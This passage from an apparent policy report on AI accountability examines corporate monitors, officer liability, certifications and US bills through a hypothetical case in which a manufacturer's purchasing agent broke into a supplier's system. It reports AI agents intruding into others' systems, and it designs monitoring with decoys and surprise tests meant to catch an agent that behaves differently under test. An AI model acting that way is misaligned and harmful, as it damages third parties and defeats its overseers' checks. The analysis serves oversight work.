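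The monitor then gives the company and prosecutors a work plan and a budget, including the number of staff and hours. Prosecutors must approve an updated estimate before each phase. The agreement caps hourly rates and sets out the monitor's access and reports. All three sides meet at least twice a year. At the end of the term, the company's leaders personally certify, under penalty of law, that its compliance programme is effective, and prosecutors decide whether to release the company.

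### HSBC's five years under a monitor

In December 2012 prosecutors charged HSBC, Europe's largest bank, with failing to guard against money laundering and with handling payments for customers under American sanctions. According to BuzzFeed News, drug traffickers had laundered more than $880 million through its accounts. HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, paid $1.9 billion and accepted Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, as its monitor. He did similar work for the US Federal Reserve and the British financial regulator.

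HSBC promised Cherkasky access to all the records and employees he reasonably asked for, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026). But BuzzFeed News reported that the bank's Swiss branch refused to let his team look through customers' accounts, and that in Sri Lanka the team had to promise to stay out of politicians' accounts. In Hong Kong, employees often became unavailable just before their interviews. The monitor could not compel anybody to cooperate and could only report the problem or ask a regulator to help.

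His January 2015 report still ran to more than a thousand pages with its appendices. In its public summary, the Justice Department said HSBC was making progress, but too slowly in its culture and technology. Some senior managers had pressed internal auditors to soften their findings, and one final audit report was more favourable as a result. The bank moved to reassign those responsible and cut their bonuses. Prosecutors might never have learned this from the bank's internal audits, which the managers had tried to influence.

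Suspicious money kept moving through HSBC. ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, by an international group of investigative journalists, describes reports that the bank's American compliance staff filed between 2013 and 2017. The reports covered 16 shell companies that had passed nearly $1.5 billion through its Hong Kong operations. These were suspicions rather than proven crimes, and a bank that improves its detection should file more such reports. BuzzFeed News describes a case that is harder to excuse, in which HSBC's Hong Kong branch let a company withdraw more than $7 million four days after American regulators went to court to shut down the company's pyramid scheme.

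Near the end of the term, the monitor's team sent prosecutors a long letter about the bank's failings, according to two people familiar with it. On 11 December 2017 the department announced that HSBC had met its obligations. Two months later the bank told shareholders that, in the monitor's view, it was not yet managing the risk of financial crime adequately in some areas.

By then HSBC had signed another deferred prosecution agreement, this time over fraud, and a third followed two years later. The monitor's job was to examine controls on money laundering and sanctions, so those agreements don't prove that he failed. HSBC says it is much safer than it was in 2012, and its financial crime staff grew from a few hundred to about 5,000. It told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, for *Money-laundering ring pushed $4billion through HSBC* (2021), that a monitor's role is to help a bank improve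 its capabilities. Prosecutors could reasonably have released a bank that had improved a lot but still had faults. But without the monitor's reports, outsiders can't judge whether HSBC had improved enough.

### The fight over the report

A member of the public, Hubert Dean Moore Jr., asked the trial court for the January 2015 report. HSBC and the Justice Department objected that employees would stop speaking freely, criminals would learn the bank's weaknesses, and foreign regulators would stop cooperating.

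In *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2016), Judge Gleeson ordered the release of the monitor's report, with employees' identities, anything that would show criminals how to exploit the bank, and five of the six country reviews blacked out. He said he needed the report to oversee the agreement, and that the public was entitled to see whether he was doing his job. On appeal, the Reporters Committee and 26 media organisations argued for publication (*HSBC Bank v. U.S*). The appeals court reversed him in 2017, holding that he had intruded on the executive's work by supervising the agreement at all (Justia, *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A*, 2017).

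BuzzFeed then sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Rudolph Contreras read the redacted report himself, and in January 2026 he let the department withhold every page. He doubted several of the department's arguments, since more redactions could have kept useful details from criminals and HSBC had promised to cooperate or face prosecution. But he ruled for the department because the British regulator swore that it had expected the whole report to stay secret and might refuse to share information in future if any of it came out. He also saw no sign that the department was hiding embarrassing failures.

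BuzzFeed and its reporter have appealed. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ*, from the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supports the department. The ruling was based largely on what regulators had expected from the start, so prosecutors who want a monitor's results to be public should say so before anyone hands over information.

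Because most reports are secret, researchers rarely learn what a monitor found or whether the company acted on it. Even with every report, they would struggle to measure how monitors affect reoffending. Prosecutors impose monitors on the companies they trust least, so those companies might reoffend more often than others even if monitors help. There are also too few monitored companies. If monitors cut the share of companies that reoffend from 20% to 10%, a researcher would need about 200 companies with monitors and 200 similar ones without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. BuzzFeed News found 17 other financial institutions that had signed deferred prosecution agreements over money laundering or sanctions since 2010, and at least four had broken the law again. Without a comparison group, that is weak evidence about whether monitors work.

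### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to appoint and pay an outside inspector comes from Indian factories. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' pollution and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably making up results.

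Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years, starting in 2009. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, without warning.
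- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but ordinary audits cited only 7%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than better auditors.

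The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. They expected the changes to depend on each other. For example, an auditor whom nobody checks could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019). India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025).

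A corporate monitor's judgments about people and procedures are harder to check than a pollution reading, but a second team can repeat a monitor's tests of an AI agent. If the team repeats a random fifth of the tests, and the monitor has misreported ten of them, the team has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those ten.

The changes tested in the Gujarat experiment would not have solved HSBC's problem, however. As far as anyone can tell, Cherkasky reported what he found, but prosecutors released the bank anyway. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, often penalised plants when it had evidence against them.

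### Who should bear the cost

Companies complain that a monitor who charges by the hour can always find something else to examine. In 2013 Apple objected to paying $1,100 an hour for a monitor a court had appointed after an e-books antitrust case. Galeotti shares this worry and requires costs to be proportionate to the offence and the company's size and profits. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists the cost limits and the compulsory meetings among the memorandum's most notable changes.

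Defenders of monitors point to the cost of another offence. Suppose a monitor would cost the manufacturer $2 million over two years, and another intrusion would do $20 million of harm. The monitor is worth the money if it lowers the chance of an intrusion by more than 10 percentage points. That seems possible while the company's controls are new, but unlikely once they have passed repeated tests. The company may object even to a worthwhile monitor, because it pays the whole fee while its suppliers get much of the benefit.

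A cap on hourly rates is reasonable because it limits what a monitor can gain by dragging out the work. But a total budget below the cost of the tests would repeat the mistake of Gujarat's cheap audits. Prosecutors should decide which tests they need and then work out a fair price.

In May 2025 the department was also reviewing every existing monitorship, according to a legal note on Mondaq. It had already ended two in March, more than a year early, at Glencore, a commodities company that had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation in 2022. Boeing's new agreement, also in May, did not require an independent monitor. Releasing a company early makes sense if it has fixed its problems sooner than expected, and it gives other companies a reason to fix theirs quickly. But when the monitor's findings are secret, the public cannot tell whether a company was released early because it had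 fixed its problems or as a favour.

### Monitors over software

The closest American model for monitoring an AI deployer is a civil antitrust case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the company used landlords' confidential data to help competitors align their prices. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025).

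Many of its terms are precise enough for an engineer to check. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software generally may not use confidential data from competing properties to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. If the software limits how far a rent can fall, it must apply the same limit to increases.

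The government alone chooses RealPage's monitor, so the company cannot propose a shortlist of lenient candidates. RealPage pays the monitor on terms the government approves. The monitor serves for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview employees, collect documents and take other necessary steps. The government can also inspect the software's code and documents about how RealPage trains it itself.

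In *Closing Costs*, Fisher (2026) supports the settlement's aims but questions whether its terms will achieve them. The monitor has to report only once a year, which is a weakness when overseeing any software company. RealPage could change its software many times between reports, although the government can ask for details of changes at any time. Code inspection would also be less useful for an agent built on a language model. An engineer can trace which data enter a rent calculation, but reading a purchasing agent's code won't show whether it will break into a supplier's system, so the monitor has to test the agent.

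Another settlement shows how a reviewer can measure results directly. In 2022 Meta settled a claim that its software for delivering housing adverts discriminated by race and sex. It later agreed to numerical limits on the gap between the people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks the figures.

The Federal Trade Commission uses outside assessors in its privacy and security orders, often requiring assessments every two years for 20 years, as in Facebook's 2012 order. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired, found its privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about millions of its users. A stricter 2019 order requires assessors to gather and test their own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers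 tell them, and lets the commission approve or remove assessors.

### A monitor for the purchasing agent

AI companies may soon have more monitors and outside auditors, because Florida's proposal would let courts order monitors and the White House Accord asks signatories to have an outside auditor. The manufacturer's monitor should be a small team. HSBC's monitor was a former prosecutor, but some of the bank's worst problems were in its computer systems. The manufacturer needs an engineer who has built agents, a security tester, an experienced buyer who knows how honest negotiations go, and an investigator to interview staff. The ban on recent or future work for the company should also cover work for the agent's developer, which has as much to lose from a bad report.

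Prosecutors could approve a panel of perhaps ten such teams and draw one at random. The manufacturer could object to a conflict of interest but not to a reputation for strictness. At the start, it would pay an outside trustee the $2 million and the cost of having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The trustee would pay the monitor a fixed fee, part of which would depend on how closely the two teams' results matched.

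The monitor should read the outside firm's copy of the logs. It also needs the agent's instructions, its permissions, the history of changes to both, and a working copy of the agent to test. The developer owns the underlying model and has promised prosecutors nothing, so the monitor could meet the same obstacle there that HSBC's monitor met abroad. Before signing the agreement, the manufacturer should get the developer to consent in writing to allow testing and to answer the monitor's questions about model changes. If the developer refuses, the manufacturer should choose another agent or limit this one to reading catalogues.

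Unannounced testing matters as much as access. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls just for the visit. The manufacturer could similarly tighten its agent's permissions for a day. The monitor should choose test dates at random and check in the logs that the agent it tested had the same settings as the one in regular use. It could also set up a decoy supplier with an unlocked computer system and let the working agent find it. If the agent broke in once in every 100 opportunities, 50 decoys would have only a 39% chance of catching it, while 300 would have a 95% chance. Simulations can easily provide that many test opportunities, and the decoys can show whether the agent behaves the same way in real work.

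Cherkasky had no power to stop a transaction, but the manufacturer's monitor should be able to suspend the agent, or just its ability to log in to outside systems, for up to 72 hours while prosecutors decide what to do. If a pause costs the company $100,000 a day and an intrusion would do $20 million of harm, a one-day pause is justified when it lowers the chance of an intrusion by at least 0.5 percentage points. The monitor should have to give written reasons for each suspension, so that prosecutors can replace a monitor who suspends the agent over minor problems.

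The monitor should write two versions of each report. The public version would give the number of tests and failures, the overdue repairs and any pauses. The confidential version would contain employees' names, suppliers' prices and weaknesses that someone could still exploit. The agreement should state this division from the start, so that nobody can later claim to have expected complete secrecy. The monitor should also be free to warn the developer about a dangerous flaw at once, because other companies may be running the same agent.

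Prosecutors should release the manufacturer from monitoring when its controls have passed two consecutive rounds of surprise tests, the second team has confirmed the results, and no serious repair is overdue. A company that meets these conditions in a year should not have to pay for a second year. If prosecutors release the manufacturer against the monitor's advice, they should publish their reasons.

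## Reaching officers, directors and insiders

A monitor can tell prosecutors that the manufacturer's agent still has too much access, but if the agent breaks in again, the shareholders pay the fine, and the manager who chose the agent's access may keep both job and bonus. Holland & Knight's *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach To Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2025) quotes Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as calling individual accountability the "strongest deterrent" against corporate misconduct, much stronger than a massive fine years later. Blanche added that prosecutors should seek a criminal resolution with a company only when they can identify a culpable person whose conduct they can fairly attribute to the company. Because it requires a guilty individual, this policy suits fraud committed by people better than an overnight intrusion by software.

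### What an officer did or knew

An officer who commits a crime, orders one or helps with one is guilty like anyone else. At the manufacturer, the obvious suspect is the head of purchasing who switched off the alerts. Federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. Prosecutors use this rule against people who work through an innocent helper, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel, and it could work well when the helper is software. If the head of purchasing had told the agent to get into the supplier's system, the rule would probably be enough to convict her.

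But she did not tell it to. Her lawyers would argue that she failed to stop the intrusion but did not cause it, since the alerts blocked nothing. Wilful blindness would show that she knew what was likely to happen, but not that she wanted it to. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, adds that under Justice Department policy, prosecutors in a hacking case must be ready to prove the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current hacking statute for intrusions like that summer's.

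Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees. He thinks only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's system could say it did not know they might do so. His argument is stronger against the head of purchasing, who had watched her own agent try to enter a supplier's system, than against a chief executive who had only read about OpenAI's agents in the newspaper. The chief executive knew much less about what the company's own agent would do.

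Officers are often easier to convict for what they do after an incident than for the incident itself. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation. The manufacturer's managers said nothing for two months after their engineers found the intrusion. Silence alone is usually not a crime, but if any of them had edited the logs, prosecuting that would have been much simpler than prosecuting the intrusion.

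Prosecutors often settle with a company and charge no individuals. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett counted 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in 104 of these cases (34%), and most of those charged were middle managers rather than top executives. A senior manager planning an offence could therefore reasonably have expected the company to take the blame. The count doesn't prove that prosecutors were lenient, because the guilty people in some of the other 202 cases may have been abroad, dead or hard to identify.

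### Officers with the power to prevent an offence

The responsible corporate officer doctrine removes the need to prove what an officer knew. It began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted him but could not agree on whether the company was guilty. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four, reasoning that the food and drug law protects people who cannot protect themselves, and that someone with a responsible share in the shipment should bear the risk.

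The Court set out the test in 1975, in the case of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about them, and found them again two months later. Park said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted, but he was convicted and fined $250. The Court held that an officer is guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and he failed to do so. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do either.

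The penalty can also be prison. In 2010 eggs from an Iowa company, Quality Egg, made thousands of people ill with salmonella. Its owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and a judge sentenced each to three months. They appealed, arguing that prison was unconstitutional for people who had not known the eggs were contaminated, and lost two to one in 2016. One judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent, so it is doubtful whether a court could jail a careful officer.

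In food and drug cases, this doctrine leaves no mens rea gap when an AI agent makes the decision, because the misdemeanour does not require proof of intent. Suppose an agent runs a refrigerated warehouse and turns off the cooling at night to save electricity. If spoiled food reaches shops, the company is guilty whoever or whatever made the decision, and so is an officer who had the authority to prevent it.

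Hacking is different, because the statute requires intent and the doctrine has mostly stayed within food, drug and environmental law. Congress could create a minor offence for officers who let an agent enter other people's systems. The present government would probably resist, since an executive order of May 2025 discourages prosecutions for regulatory offences that require no guilty mind. It would at least be easy to establish who could have prevented the offence, because the manufacturer's software records exactly who could have changed the agent's permissions, whereas it is hard to establish who could have got rid of the rats in a company of 36,000 people.

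### Signed certifications

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress made it harder for executives to say that they had left the accounts to others. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must sign two certificates with every annual and quarterly report. The first states that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains nothing materially false, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. It also states that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by the people who run them. An officer who signs the second certificate knowing it is wrong faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

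The first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and some testified that Scrushy had known about the fraud, but in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. His signature on the company's financial reports established that he vouched for the figures, but prosecutors still had to prove he knew they were false.

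Researchers have mainly studied how investors respond to certificates. In summer 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath by a fixed date. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the market did not react to the certificates. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose when their executives certified. She suggested that investors may learn more from a signature at a bank because banks are harder for outsiders to see into. If so, certificates could be useful for AI agents, whose behaviour outsiders can hardly see. But neither study measured whether executives became more honest.

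An experiment published in 2012 seemed to show that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to replicate it in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper a year later, after other researchers found fabricated data. A signature probably does little by itself, but it can make someone check before signing and remove the excuse of not having been told.

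### Responsibilities assigned in advance

British financial regulators went further after the 2008 crisis, when they found that they could seldom show which banker had been responsible for what. The Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. It works like this:

1. A firm chooses a person for each senior role, and regulators must approve them before they start.
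2. Each senior manager has a written statement of what they are responsible for. Larger firms also keep a map showing how the statements fit together, so that no important area lacks an owner.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators look up whose area it was.
4. They can fine or ban that person if they prove that the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

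Parliament first passed a version that reversed the burden of proof, requiring a manager to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but repealed that version before it came into force.

The case closest to an AI deployer's is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, found that Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances of its own readiness without making sure TSB tested them. It fined him £81,620 in 2023. An executive who buys an agent and trusts the developer's word that it won't hack anyone is in much the same position. However, Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, and TSB itself had paid about 600 times as much, £48.65 million.

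In a December 2020 evaluation, the authority reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own supervisor, and there was no comparison with firms outside the regime. A year earlier, the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices conduct, had talked to banks and found that many could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Regulators have completed only a handful of cases against senior managers. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed making the regime less burdensome while keeping assigned responsibilities.

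Those responsibilities may be useful even if regulators rarely punish anyone, because a company that can't immediately say who holds them has found a problem. Before the July 2026 intrusions, for example, it would have been reasonable to ask any company testing hacking agents which executive was responsible for keeping the agents inside the test.

### The board's duty of oversight

Directors seldom know enough about an offence to be guilty of it. But in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose staff had paid doctors for referring patients. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Carelessness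 is not enough to make them liable, so for many years shareholders nearly always lost.

Shareholders' chances improved after *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a Texas company that made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Inspectors and the company's own tests had found problems for years. Its board had no food safety committee, no rule that managers report on food safety, and no regular time to discuss it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholder lawsuit go ahead and held that following the food regulations did not show that the board itself was overseeing safety. In 2023 a lower Delaware court held in a case about McDonald's that officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

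The manufacturer's directors never asked about its purchasing agents, but they would still have a fair defence because buying parts is only one of many things their company does. The directors of a company that sells AI agents are in a position closer to that of Blue Bell's directors. If its agents break into other people's systems, its only product has failed, so its board should receive regular reports on that risk.

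Oversight lawsuits have two weaknesses as deterrents. Any damages go to the company, so the supplier whose system crashed gets nothing from them. And directors rarely pay out of their own pockets. Boeing's directors settled a claim over their oversight of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021, and insurers covered the whole sum.

### Arguments over personal liability

Prosecutors have reason to pursue individuals because managers, unlike companies, can go to prison, and most of them dread even a trial. Managers may also give evidence about others. A purchasing manager facing three years in prison, for example, may tell prosecutors who set the agent's targets. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether the heads of AI companies would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever their systems broke the law.

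Personal penalties might deter individuals, but the evidence is weaker than intuition suggests. Simpson and colleagues found no consistent effect of punishment on individuals, perhaps because punishment is so unlikely. People can easily ignore a long sentence that almost nobody receives. Giving a named person a duty, with a modest penalty for failing in it, makes it more likely that somebody will answer for a failure. On this view, the useful parts of the two regimes are the British map of responsibilities and the American prison sentence for lying.

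Critics worry most about scapegoats. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the person nearest to a failed machine a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving and had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

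Vasquez bore some blame, which is partly why this kind of scapegoating is hard to resist. The manufacturer could easily create a similar job. If its agents ask permission for 200 outside logins a day and one clerk has two minutes for each, the clerk will spend nearly seven hours a day on them and sooner or later approve a bad one. Liability should fall on whoever decided how many requests the clerk would get, and nobody should be responsible for an agent they have no power to stop.

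Another objection to personal liability is that the company or its insurer may pay. An American company can usually pay its officers' legal costs, and it can often cover their civil penalties too if they acted in good faith. Insurers will generally not cover deliberate crimes after a final judgment, but most cases settle before reaching one. This weakens fines more than other sanctions, because nobody can serve an executive's prison sentence or industry ban for them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also forbids firms to insure anyone against its fines.

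Good managers may also refuse the job. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009) examined more than 8,000 companies. After the act, premiums for directors' insurance more than doubled and directors' pay rose, but boards grew. So people kept taking the job but charged more for it, which small companies might struggle to pay. Prison for an honest mistake could drive people away where higher paperwork risks did not, which is a good reason to reserve it for people who lie or knowingly let an offence continue.

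### Who would sign at the manufacturer

The manufacturer could name five people before it switches its agents on, and four of them would sign a certificate each quarter:

| Person | Responsible for | What they would certify |
|---|---|---|
| Head of purchasing | The agent's goals and how the company uses its results | The attached targets are the ones in force, and she has reported every incident she knows of |
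| Chief technology officer | Access, logs and the means of stopping the agent | The agent's permissions match the attached list, the outside copy of the logs is complete, and the last test of the stop control halted every copy |
| Head of compliance | Tests and alerts | The number of tests, failures and unresolved alerts, and that nobody in purchasing can change the alert settings |
| Chief executive | Money, staff and repairs | The other three have signed, and the attached list of overdue repairs is complete |
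| A named director | Telling the board | No certificate, but the minutes record what the board heard and decided |

Each person certifies only facts that they can check beforehand and an outsider can check afterwards. Nobody certifies that the agent will obey the law, because nobody could honestly do so. Even at a rate of one intrusion per 10,000 negotiations, there is a 22% chance of at least one intrusion in any quarter. Executives who had to promise there would be none would learn to sign things they don't believe.

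The head of purchasing switched off the alerts only a month before the intrusion, so a quarterly certificate might have come too late. The person responsible for the alerts and permissions should therefore have to sign for any change to them the same day. The head of purchasing would then have had to ask the head of compliance to switch the alerts off, and give a reason. If she had found a way round this, she would have had to admit it or lie in her next certificate.

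None of this needs a new statute if the manufacturer is already negotiating a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors can make the certificates a term of the agreement, and lying to a federal department about a material fact is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A signer whose certificate is wrong through carelessness should lose part of a bonus the first time and the job the second. Without such an agreement, a company could write the same duties into its managers' contracts, but it could only dismiss or sue managers who breached them.

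The manufacturer's chief technology officer can certify that the agent passed its tests. The main gap is that the officer cannot certify that the developer has left the model unchanged since then. The officer should be able to attach a similar statement from a named person at the developer, and to record on the certificate if the developer refuses to provide one.

### Bills on AI executives

Several bills in Congress would increase the risks that people at AI companies face. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to the headline of Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the act would make AI developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time". Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the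 bill, but LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* only that they planned to.

The most detailed account of its terms comes from Taiwan. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in two main ways:

- Someone who operates an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
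- A developer would face the same liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

The bill is stricter on developers than on deployers. Developers are held to "should have known", which is a test of carelessness, and after July 2026 hardly any leading developer could claim not to know that its agents can hack. The manufacturer, as a deployer, would be liable only if somebody there knew what the agent was likely to do, so the bill would cover a head of purchasing who saw the first attempt but not one who never read her alerts. Two days earlier, Hawley had described a simpler scheme, in which companies answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That scheme would cover a manager who ignored an obvious danger, even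 if she wasn't sure of it.

Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. But the reported terms refer to operators and developers, which will usually be companies, and a company's guilt does not make its chief executive guilty. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the executive did and knew, unless the final text names a responsible officer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit criminal law in such cases. His proposals were mostly civil. According to LaCasse, he suggested letting victims sue over AI hacking and holding developers and deployers strictly liable when a cyberattack causes death or serious injury.

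The harshest personal penalties are in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, and pause work on advanced AI. People who violate the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill concerns what companies build rather than what their agents do, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Several current employees of AI companies publicly endorsed the bill.

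Other bills would mainly penalise companies, but an officer could be asked to certify compliance with them. The AI Kill Switch Act would make leading developers build the capacity to shut down or slow their models and report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports a penalty of up to $20 million per violation. A named engineer can test and certify whether a shutdown works. Senators were also discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions, as Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September. That proof should have an author who faces personal consequences if it is wrong.

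Another bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write standards for identifying agents on a network. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, saying that companies should "know exactly who's behind them". The supplier would benefit if the identification record gave the name and telephone number of a person at the manufacturer who could stop the agent at any hour.

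### Paying and protecting informants

If an officer signs a false certificate, the people most likely to notice are those who work on the agent, and they risk a lot by reporting it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them. Of the employees who could be identified, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important duties.

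Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where an informant can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. The Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The Justice Department's Criminal Division started a similar scheme in 2024 for offences other programmes missed, and added subjects such as sanctions and tariff evasion in 2025. The department's new fraud division will also create a programme to encourage substantial tips about business fraud, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026).

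An engineer at the manufacturer would probably get nothing from the Criminal Division's scheme, which does not cover hacking and pays informants only from a company's forfeited gains, if those exceed $1 million. The manufacturer did $20 million of harm but saved only a few hundred thousand dollars on parts. Agents could often cause harm much larger than the company's gain, so a reward should depend on the fine instead. At 10% of a $16 million fine, the engineer would receive $1.6 million. Reporting might cost her two years' pay, say $400,000, in which case it would be worth doing if she thought the chance of a conviction was above 25%.

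A reward also puts pressure on the company, which has at most 120 days after an internal report to qualify for the whistleblower exception in the March 2026 policy. Managers who know that any of 40 engineers could go to the authorities have a reason to report the problem first.

Laws against retaliation are patchier. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of public companies who report certain frauds, but these may not include an intrusion into a supplier's system. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, but these laws cover few companies. California's, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to deal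 with it. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update their directors on the reports every quarter. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The manufacturer is not a developer, and its intrusion caused one-fiftieth of that dollar amount in damage.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

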